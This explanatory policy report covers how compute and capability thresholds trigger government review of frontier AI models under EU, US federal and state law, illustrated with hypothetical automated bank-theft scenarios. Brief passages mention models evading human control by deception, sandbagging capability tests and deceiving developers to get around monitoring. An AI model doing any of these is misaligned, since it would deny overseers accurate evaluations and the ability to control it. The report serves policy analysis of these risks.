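# Capability thresholds that trigger government review of frontier AI models, and whether automated financial theft should be one

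## Capability thresholds and the reviews they trigger

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a rule or company policy requires some action, ranging from a letter to a regulator to a ban on release. The thresholds discussed here apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Governments and developers have mostly set thresholds for a few dangers: help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, and models that evade human control or automate AI research. Whether a demonstrated ability to empty bank accounts belongs on that list is a newer question.

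Regulators in nearly every field use thresholds to decide who must comply with which rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that most risks rise continuously while a threshold is set at a single point, so every threshold is a compromise between the danger lawmakers care about and something they can measure.

### From screen to consequence

A working threshold is one link in a chain of five steps.

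1. A screen selects models. Testing is expensive, so some cheap criterion has to pick out the few models worth the trouble.
2. A test measures what those models can do.
3. Testers compare the result with a line that somebody fixed beforehand.
4. A named body decides what to do about the result. It may be a regulator, an intelligence agency or the developer's own board.
5. A consequence follows: notification of the government, extra safeguards (refusals, filters, limits on access), release to a few customers only, or no release at all.

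In a hypothetical example, a country tests every model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs). Testers connect each model to a mock bank with 20 fictitious accounts and count how many it empties. The threshold is five. One model empties eight, and the financial regulator confirms the finding. The developer may then offer that model only to vetted customers.

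*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that thresholds have to be set before testing because companies have strong incentives to find a result acceptable once they have seen it. The steps after the test matter just as much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI rated the model "High" under its own policy and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so any restriction had to come from outside the policy.

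A government can also publish some parts of its review process and keep others secret. US export controls have worked this way for decades, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Officials published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that brought a product under the rules, but kept their assessment methods classified.

### Four kinds of line

A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used in training, so applying it doesn't require running the finished model. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as complete a certain attack or guide a novice through a certain laboratory procedure. The two can give opposite results for the same models, as in the following example with invented numbers.

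| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Attack exercises completed, out of 40 | 6 | 27 |
| Compute line at 10²⁶ FLOP | crossed | not crossed |
| Capability line at 20 exercises | not crossed | crossed |

Model A is large and general, and its developer never trained it much on security work. Model B started smaller, but its developer put it through long reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on programming tasks, gave it tools, and lets it compute for hours on each problem. Under a law with only the compute line, the regulator reviews A and misses B. Using the compute line to decide which models take the capability test hardly helps, because B still isn't tested. If the regulator lowers the cutoff for testing to 10²⁵ FLOP, both models take the test, and only B fails it.

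A risk threshold is based on expected harm, which Koessler and colleagues define by likelihood and severity together. In their cybercrime example, a system may add no more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Suppose criminals have a 4% chance each year of causing a single loss of $500 million, and the rule allows one extra percentage point. A public release of Model B would break the rule if it raised the chance to 6%, but releasing the same model to fifty vetted security firms would be allowed if it raised the chance to 4.3%. Other industries already use such figures. The US aviation standard, for example, limits the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. AI has very little of the good statistical data that aviation can draw on.

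An incident threshold triggers a review after something has happened, such as a theft above a certain sum or a certain number of similar reports. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists patterns in incident reports among the possible triggers for a fresh assessment, alongside demonstrated capabilities and particular uses. Regulators don't have to forecast harm under this approach, but the first victims are harmed before the review begins, and somebody must show that the model made a difference. For this, Koessler and colleagues borrow the legal "but-for" test, under which the model counts as a cause only if the harm would not have occurred without it. For example, a bank that loses $3 million to a gang using a chatbot might have lost the money even if the gang had not used one.

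### Capability, propensity and risk

A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries hard to get it to, while its propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. A model that empties mock accounts when instructed may never touch an account otherwise, and a much weaker model may often overstep its instructions. Risk depends on both capability and propensity, and on how many malicious people want to use the model, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold and still pose little risk if few people can access it or its likely targets have strong defences.

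A model's test results may differ widely depending on whether safeguards such as refusals and filters are switched on. The US executive order of October 2023 classified models by their dangerous abilities, even if developers supplied them with technical safeguards against the use of those abilities (Federal Register, 2023). That seems right for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, because safeguards can fail and intruders can steal a copy that lacks them. A decision about release also has to consider the model with its safeguards on, since most people will get that version.

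Evidence of a capability also varies in strength. A model may demonstrate the capability by completing the task, in a test or in real use, or observers may infer it from the model's size, its scores on related tests, or the developer's inability to rule it out. The last kind of inference is common. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold.

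It is hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. One success shows that the model has it, but a hundred failures may show only that the testers chose poor prompts or gave the model poor tools. The effort to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and a negative result is about as reliable as the elicitation behind it. A rule that requires a demonstrated capability will therefore sometimes trigger review late, while a rule that accepts inference will hold up some harmless models.

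### Notification, review and licensing

Under a notification duty, the developer tells the government that a model exists and perhaps what its tests found, but officials do not have to act on this information. In a review, officials examine the model themselves. A pre-release review takes place before the developer makes the model widely available. Under licensing, the developer may not train or release the model without permission.

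Koessler and colleagues mention that once a company has reported a crossed threshold, a regulator might have the right to veto the company's decision, or the company might need the regulator's permission to proceed. If the regulator is slow to respond, a company subject to a veto can go ahead with the release, while one that needs permission has to wait.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a clear form of licensing, in which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. US practice is harder to classify. The June 2026 order, as printed in the Federal Register, provides for up to 30 days of government access before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners, and it expressly disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nonetheless calls the result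 a "de facto" licensing system.

### Compute as the filter, capability as the trigger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for using compute as the first filter. Developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts, and cloud providers can verify the figure without seeing trade secrets. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold but keeps the same methods gets a weaker model, so there is little point in evading it this way. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares small firms. The paper estimates that the compute for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶.

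They treat compute as only a rough proxy for risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss (its prediction error), loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is loose, and the one between compute and risk is looser still. They would therefore have a compute threshold trigger only modest duties: notification, testing, and precautions that the developer can drop if the tests find no cause for concern. Capability tests would then determine any more burdensome measures.

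Koessler and colleagues write that expected harm should in theory decide everything, but that nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Past incidents are few, and rare catastrophes are hard to quantify. Companies also know the models, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers. The researchers therefore recommend setting capability thresholds by working backwards from harm. A regulator or company first states how much harm is tolerable, then traces the paths from ability to harm, and then sets the trigger at the level of ability where harm would exceed the limit. For theft, this would mean choosing a tolerable loss before choosing the number of mock accounts. Without such a procedure, the threshold for one danger may allow far more harm than the threshold for another, and nobody would notice.

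This division of labour is sound in principle because it matches the burden of each duty to the strength of the evidence, but there are problems with the measurements.

Compute thresholds become outdated as methods improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who thinks the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain and changes so quickly that a number fixed in law will probably not reduce the danger. If, for illustration, better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years and less than 10²⁵ during the fourth. A regulator who lowers the threshold to keep up will cover more and more small developers, a dilemma that Heim and Koessler acknowledge.

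Their advice to count only pre-training, the large first training run, has held up worst. They reasoned that later fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute, and that such enhancements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. By January 2026, reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering had become more important relative to pre-training, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Yet none of the existing compute rules surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches any duty to compute used in running a model. Model B in the table is plausible, because Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways, cited in the same paper, to reach frontier ability while staying under a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model is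 run.

One remedy is to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a system as frontier if it is within a year of the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. That definition would probably cover Model B. It also requires some testing before it can be applied, though general benchmarks cost much less than a staged attack on a mock bank.

Heim and Koessler list several faults in capability tests. Small changes in a prompt can produce large changes in the result. Companies can choose favorable tests, and a company or even a deceptive model could deliberately lower the score, which researchers call sandbagging. Regulators may lack the expertise to check the results. Koessler and colleagues add that companies tend to ask whether an ability could cause great harm and neglect how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold too strict. A theft threshold could be too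 strict for the same reason if its drafters ignored how often banks stop or reverse fraudulent payments.

Compute can still serve as a first filter if the threshold is set well below the level that worries anyone, and if regulators have another way to review models that are unusually capable for their size. Regulators have to rely more on the capability test than they did in 2024, so its quality is the main concern.

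### Executive Order 14110 and the Seoul commitments

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, was an early attempt to put these ideas into US policy. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" largely by whether the model performed at a high level, or could easily be made to, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety. Its three examples were helping non-experts to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control by deception. The list was open-ended, so theft large enough to threaten the national economy could have met the definition, but the order did not name it.

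The duty to report depended on how much compute was used to train a model. Until the Secretary of Commerce set better criteria, it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model's weights (its numerical parameters), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They did not need permission to release a model. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, 2025).

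On 21 May 2024 the governments of the UK and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments, in which 16 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". In the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model at all. Under the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company could define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or context of use, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had crossed them. Safeguards counted in the developer's favour, whereas they made no difference under the US definition. Each company also set its own thresholds, ran the tests and decided how to act on the results, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

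According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that there was still no single accepted set.

The Seoul promises continue in the safety frameworks that developers publish. The order of June 2026 has taken the place of the 2023 order, and it relies on a classified test of cyber capability instead of a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Legislators have written binding duties into the EU's AI Act and into state laws such as California's SB 53, and they are still adding to these duties. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals in November 2026 that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories.

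## The capabilities named in European and US state law

The EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois impose duties on developers of frontier models. All four laws use a compute threshold to determine which models they cover. The AI Act defines systemic risk only in general terms, and a voluntary code lists the dangerous capabilities. The state laws instead list them in the statute, including theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight that causes a loss of more than $1 billion.

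### How a model comes under the EU rules

Model B from the earlier table was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and completed 27 of 40 attack exercises. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* treats a model as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, so Model B qualifies. Heavier duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

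Under the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters that class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition depends on how close a model is to the frontier, not on whether it can do a particular dangerous task. An otherwise mediocre model that was unusually good at automated financial theft would not obviously qualify.

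It is hard to measure how close a model is to the frontier, so the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Model B's training compute is four times that figure but less than half of California's threshold.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer then has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. *Recital 112*, a part of the act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance. If Model B's developer commits the computing budget on 1 March, it has to notify the Commission by 15 March, perhaps months before there is a finished model to test.

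Along with the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. A developer who notifies before training can only forecast those capabilities. The developer also bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the class if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. Model B's 27 attack exercises would make it hard to argue for an exception.

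The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. Annex XIII of the act lists the criteria it must consider. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, training data, compute, and the kinds of input and output. They also include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many customers it has. Autonomy and tools would probably be the Commission's best grounds for designating a small model that was unusually good at stealing. The developer of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

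This second route partly addresses the objection that compute thresholds become outdated. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ figure by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, though the official text of 27 July 2026 still used that figure.

### The four risks in the Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders. The act leaves it to the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to specify which abilities they should test for. Developers may sign the code to show that they comply with the act.

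The Code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The concern is that a model makes such weapons easier to develop or use.
- **Loss of control.** People might become unable to direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence.** This covers help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including help that lowers the skill an attacker needs.
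- **Harmful manipulation.** Here a model distorts beliefs or behaviour by persuading or deceiving large populations or people who make important decisions.

The Code does not list financial theft as a separate risk. An agent that broke into banks' systems could come under cyber offence. One that phoned pensioners and persuaded them to transfer their savings would fit the list less well, although harmful manipulation might cover it if the campaign were large enough. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four listed, so a developer could add theft to its own list, but the Code does not require it to treat theft as a category with its own test.

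A signatory sets risk tiers for each of the four risks. It must define the tiers by capabilities, though it may add other measures such as propensities or estimates of harm. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory also describes the safeguards it expects to need as the model reaches higher tiers.

If a developer set tiers for theft, the lowest might cover models that can explain known frauds. The next might cover models that can empty a mock account with an expert's help, and the highest might cover models that can empty many mock accounts unaided. The developer would still have to decide how many accounts to include, how well to defend the mock bank and how much help to allow. Two signatories could make very different choices and both have measurable tiers.

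The Code also commits a signatory to go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. As under the Seoul commitments, the company sets the limit and makes the first decision on whether to proceed, but under the Code it must also send its framework and a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The act's duties also bind companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025 and has to show by other means that it complies.

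### What the Commission can do with a dangerous model

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can start by requesting documents and information, as the European Commission's *Article 91* describes. It can also evaluate a model itself, and the preamble text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* allows independent experts to do so on the AI Office's behalf.

The strongest measures are in Article 93 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission may ask a developer to add safeguards if its evaluation of a model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It may also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may begin a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission makes such a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

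These powers do not amount to a licence, because Model B's developer must notify the Commission but does not have to wait for approval before release. If the AI Office discovers a month after release that the model can empty accounts at many banks, it can still act. A recall would help much less if the developer had published the weights, because people would already have copies.

The Commission does not appear to have made much public use of its new powers. By early October 2026, it was not known to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model or ordered such a model to be restricted or recalled. But the powers were only two months old, and the Commission can request information from companies and hold talks with them in private, so the public record shows little about how strictly the AI Office is supervising developers.

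### Catastrophic risk in California's SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train and imposed duties that began before training. Its successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and is mainly about transparency.

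The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, whereas Heim and Koessler would have counted only the first training run. Model B is still below this threshold, so the law does not cover it.

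A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to these companies.

The central term is "catastrophic risk". It has five elements, and a danger must meet all of them:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. The developer's handling or release of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
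3. The harm is either death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or property damage or loss of more than $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits one of several listed acts without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

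The listed acts are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Theft includes "theft by false pretense", which means getting property by lying to its owner. The clause therefore covers both an agent that breaks into accounts and one that tricks people into sending it money.

Under SB 53, property can be tangible or intangible, so bank balances and cryptocurrency presumably count. The law excludes losses in the value of shares. If thieves took $200 million from a bank and the bank's market value then fell by $3 billion, only the $200 million would count.

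The causal test is fairly loose. The developer's conduct must contribute materially to the harm, which seems easier to show than the "but-for" link that Koessler and colleagues discuss. A model that made a theft much faster could meet the test even if the thieves might eventually have succeeded without it. The law excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, and from lawful federal government activity.

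The requirement about human oversight is harder to interpret. If a criminal gives an agent a list of banks and approves every transfer before the agent makes it, a human is supervising the agent, but in order to steal. On a plain reading, the clause covers neither the theft nor any cyberattack involved, because the words "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" apply to both. The clause probably does apply if the criminal types one instruction and leaves the agent to work unsupervised.

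A court might decide that oversight is meaningful only when the person would stop a crime. The legislature's findings, which mention malicious use and AI-enabled hacking, offer some support for this, as does the act's requirement that courts interpret it liberally in light of its purposes. But supervision does not ordinarily imply good intentions, and the legislators could have written "authorized supervision" if they had meant it. The plain reading seems more likely, and it would leave a closely supervised criminal operation outside the theft clause, however much money it took.

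### What the definition triggers

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose such a risk, the safeguards they apply, and how they use outside evaluators. They must review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

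SB 53's theft clause describes an act and sets a level of harm, $1 billion in losses, but it doesn't specify how good at stealing a model has to be. The developer works that out by reasoning backwards from the loss figure to a level of ability, as in Koessler and colleagues' method. This is how the clause becomes relevant to capability testing.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, with basic information such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain how far third parties took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

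A developer can release a model at the same moment it publishes the report, and the act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to block the release. A company that broke its own framework would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.005% of that revenue. The penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties.

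Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The category relevant to theft is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A $900 million theft by an agent would probably not be reportable on that ground, because the harm would be below the statutory figure. It might be reportable on another ground if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring. Two further categories, stolen model weights and loss of control, require death or bodily injury.

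The protection for whistleblowers has a similar weakness. It covers an employee who assesses these risks and reports a specific and substantial danger to "public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. A huge theft might meet the definition of catastrophic risk without endangering anyone's health or safety in the usual sense. The employee would have a stronger claim to protection if they reported that the company had violated the act, for example by publishing a misleading risk assessment.

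SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. This review covers the compute threshold but not the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the $1 billion figure and the theft clause.

### The versions in New York and Illinois

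An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that they themselves judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no such ban. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the replacement, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (27 March 2026).

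Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. It was the third such state law and went further than the others by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Both states adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the theft clause, the single-incident requirement and the figure of more than $1 billion. They also use the same compute threshold of 10²⁶ and revenue threshold of $500 million. The laws differ in reporting and enforcement.

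| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
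| Disclosure statement needed to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Maximum penalty for the main violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million for each later one | $1 million, then $3 million for each later one |

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which makes the statement a little like a licence. Its listed contents are the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, so a developer could file a complete statement even if its model had emptied every account in a test.

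New York's choice of agency may matter more for theft. The Department of Financial Services supervises banks, so the officials who receive reports about AI models will work in the same department as those who know the banks' defences. The new office can also make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, and it might use this power to ask developers for the results of theft tests. Making release conditional on those results would be much harder to justify, because the act gives the office no general power to approve models.

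Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to the unredacted versions of published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

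This audit checks compliance and does not decide whether a model is safe. An auditor could point out that a framework contains no threshold for theft even though the statute names theft as a possible catastrophe, but could not choose a threshold for the company or stop a release. Still, an outside auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company had ignored its own rules, which is difficult to see from a published framework. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not require them.

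Developers are unlikely to make a separate model for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together create a de facto national standard. If so, the theft clause and any problems with its wording are part of that standard.

### $5,000 from each of 200,000 accounts

Suppose an AI agent takes $5,000 from each of 200,000 bank accounts, acting throughout without meaningful human oversight. The total is:

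200,000 × $5,000 = $1,000,000,000

The state laws require more than $1 billion, so this theft falls just short. One more account would bring the total to $1,000,005,000, which is above the dollar threshold.

The result also depends on whether recovered money counts as a loss. If banks froze and returned 10% of the stolen funds within a week, the lasting loss would be about $900 million. The statutes refer to property damage or loss but do not specify whether later recoveries reduce it. A prosecutor would probably argue that the loss was complete when the money left the accounts, while a developer would point to the victims' final loss.

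It is harder to say whether 200,001 thefts can be a "single incident". None of the three laws defines that phrase, and the answer probably depends on how the thefts are connected, as three versions of the example show.

- **One weekend.** An agent finds one flaw at a company that processes payments for many banks, and uses it to empty all the accounts between Friday night and Sunday. This looks like a single incident with many victims, much as a factory explosion does.
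- **Eight months.** An agent follows one standing instruction but uses different methods at 60 banks, stopping and starting as the banks improve their defences. There is one plan and one agent, but there are many separate intrusions.
- **Forty gangs.** Each gang runs its own copy of the same model and takes slightly more than $25 million. The total again exceeds $1 billion, but the gangs have never heard of each other. It would be very difficult to call this one incident.

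California criminal law offers an imperfect comparison for the eight-month version. In *People v. Bailey* (1961), the state's Supreme Court treated a series of payments obtained by false pretences as one theft because they came from one intention and one plan. Similar reasoning would favour combining the agent's thefts. But Bailey took money from a single welfare office, while the agent robs 200,001 people through 60 banks. The case also concerned how to charge a thief, whereas SB 53 concerns what a developer must assess and report.

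The single-incident requirement serves a sensible purpose. Without it, small harms could add up until almost any widely used model came close to the definition of catastrophe. A popular model might, for example, play some part in a million unrelated scams of $1,100 each, for a total of $1.1 billion. But the requirement also excludes the forty gangs, even though the total loss could be the same as in the weekend theft and the victims would be no better off. That pattern seems quite likely if a capable model becomes widely available.

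The framework duty can apply before any theft happens, because catastrophic risk depends on what is foreseeable. A developer whose model empties mock accounts at many simulated banks in a test should therefore ask whether the weekend theft could realistically happen. The three laws do not require that test. A developer could also reasonably conclude that real banks would stop the transfers long before the total reached $1 billion, and publish that conclusion.

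EU law defines systemic risk differently. According to the text quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on such things as public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which roughly means through the products and services that depend on the model. The definition sets no monetary threshold and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

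The forty gangs therefore fit the EU definition better than the Californian one. Their thefts spread because many people have the same capable model, which is close to what the EU definition describes. The weekend theft is a less obvious case. It could have a significant impact on the market if people lost confidence in electronic payments, and property is a fundamental right under the EU's charter. But $1 billion is small compared with the EU economy, and a single flaw at one payment company might be more a problem with that company's security than with AI.

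The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" could also exclude some thefts. If criminals could do the same thing with a much weaker model, the risk would not come from the capabilities that set frontier models apart. A regulator would want to compare the frontier model with older ones on the same mock banks. If the new model emptied 19 of 20 accounts, the regulator would have little reason to blame frontier capability if the older models emptied 18, but much more if they emptied none.

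The example could therefore be a systemic risk under EU law, but its $1 billion total would not be enough to decide that. The Commission would also have to consider how widely the method worked, whether banks could block it, and how much the frontier model contributed. The Commission therefore has more discretion than a Californian official, and developers have less certainty about where the threshold is.

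The EU's reporting duty is also broader than California's for this kind of harm. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, which the act defines to include serious harm to property, with no minimum sum. A theft of $50 million could plausibly qualify, but it would fall well short of California's $1 billion threshold.

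## The US order of June 2026 and its classified cyber threshold

Under the European and state laws, developers mostly decide for themselves how capable a model has to be before they restrict it. The US federal government sets the threshold itself in one field, cyber attack, and keeps it classified. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview worried his technology advisers. The order asks, but does not require, developers to give officials early access to any model above the threshold.

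Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, examine major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Further agreements followed in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could affect how and when models came out.

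### How a model becomes "covered"

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) assigns the main work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. It gave them 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

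The director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, but the order is not entirely clear about what that decision covers. The phrase "such a determination" follows a clause about determining the threshold, so on a strict reading the director only sets the threshold. Somebody also has to decide whether a particular model has crossed it, and commentators generally assume that the director does this too.

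In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects to having one official both write the standard and apply it, because no outside expert could then catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments and that government agencies make the final decision. These centres face limits on outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. But they work under Defense Department contracts, and the NSA is part of that department, so the proposal would protect the assessment from the developers' influence better than from the NSA's.

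Developers can choose whether to take part in the framework, but they have no right to decline the label. Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group Abundance Institute, complained that the designation rests on a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). A developer might not learn the result, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

Koopman is right about the text, but in practice the NSA can't test a model without access to it. A developer can ask for a determination while the model is still in development. If it doesn't, the NSA may have to wait for the release and test the model as any customer could, which is too late for a pre-release review, so the label mainly affects companies that cooperate.

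### Thirty days, counted from the first partners

A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many news reports describe this as 30 days before public release, which can come later. If a developer planned to give a model to its first outside partners on 1 October, officials could have it from 1 September. If the partners then used it for four weeks before the public release, officials would have had it for 58 days by that release. But the order sets no minimum gap between the two releases, so the developer could also release the model to partners and the public on the same day.

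The draft that Trump was due to sign in May allowed a window of up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports the industry's argument that a longer window would slow product releases. Trump called off the signing at the last minute and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026).

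The signed version also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the three agencies must consult, but it gave the decision to the NSA. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department had been arguing over who should test models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

The 30-day review may be too short to find a model's risks, according to the Congressional Research Service, which also lists developers who choose not to take part and criteria that are too narrow among the order's possible gaps. The order gives no instructions for what happens if officials find something alarming near the end of the review. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum review period, which would put the burden of a slow review on the officials who conduct it. The developer could release the model once the period ended, unless the government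 invoked a specific legal power and explained why.

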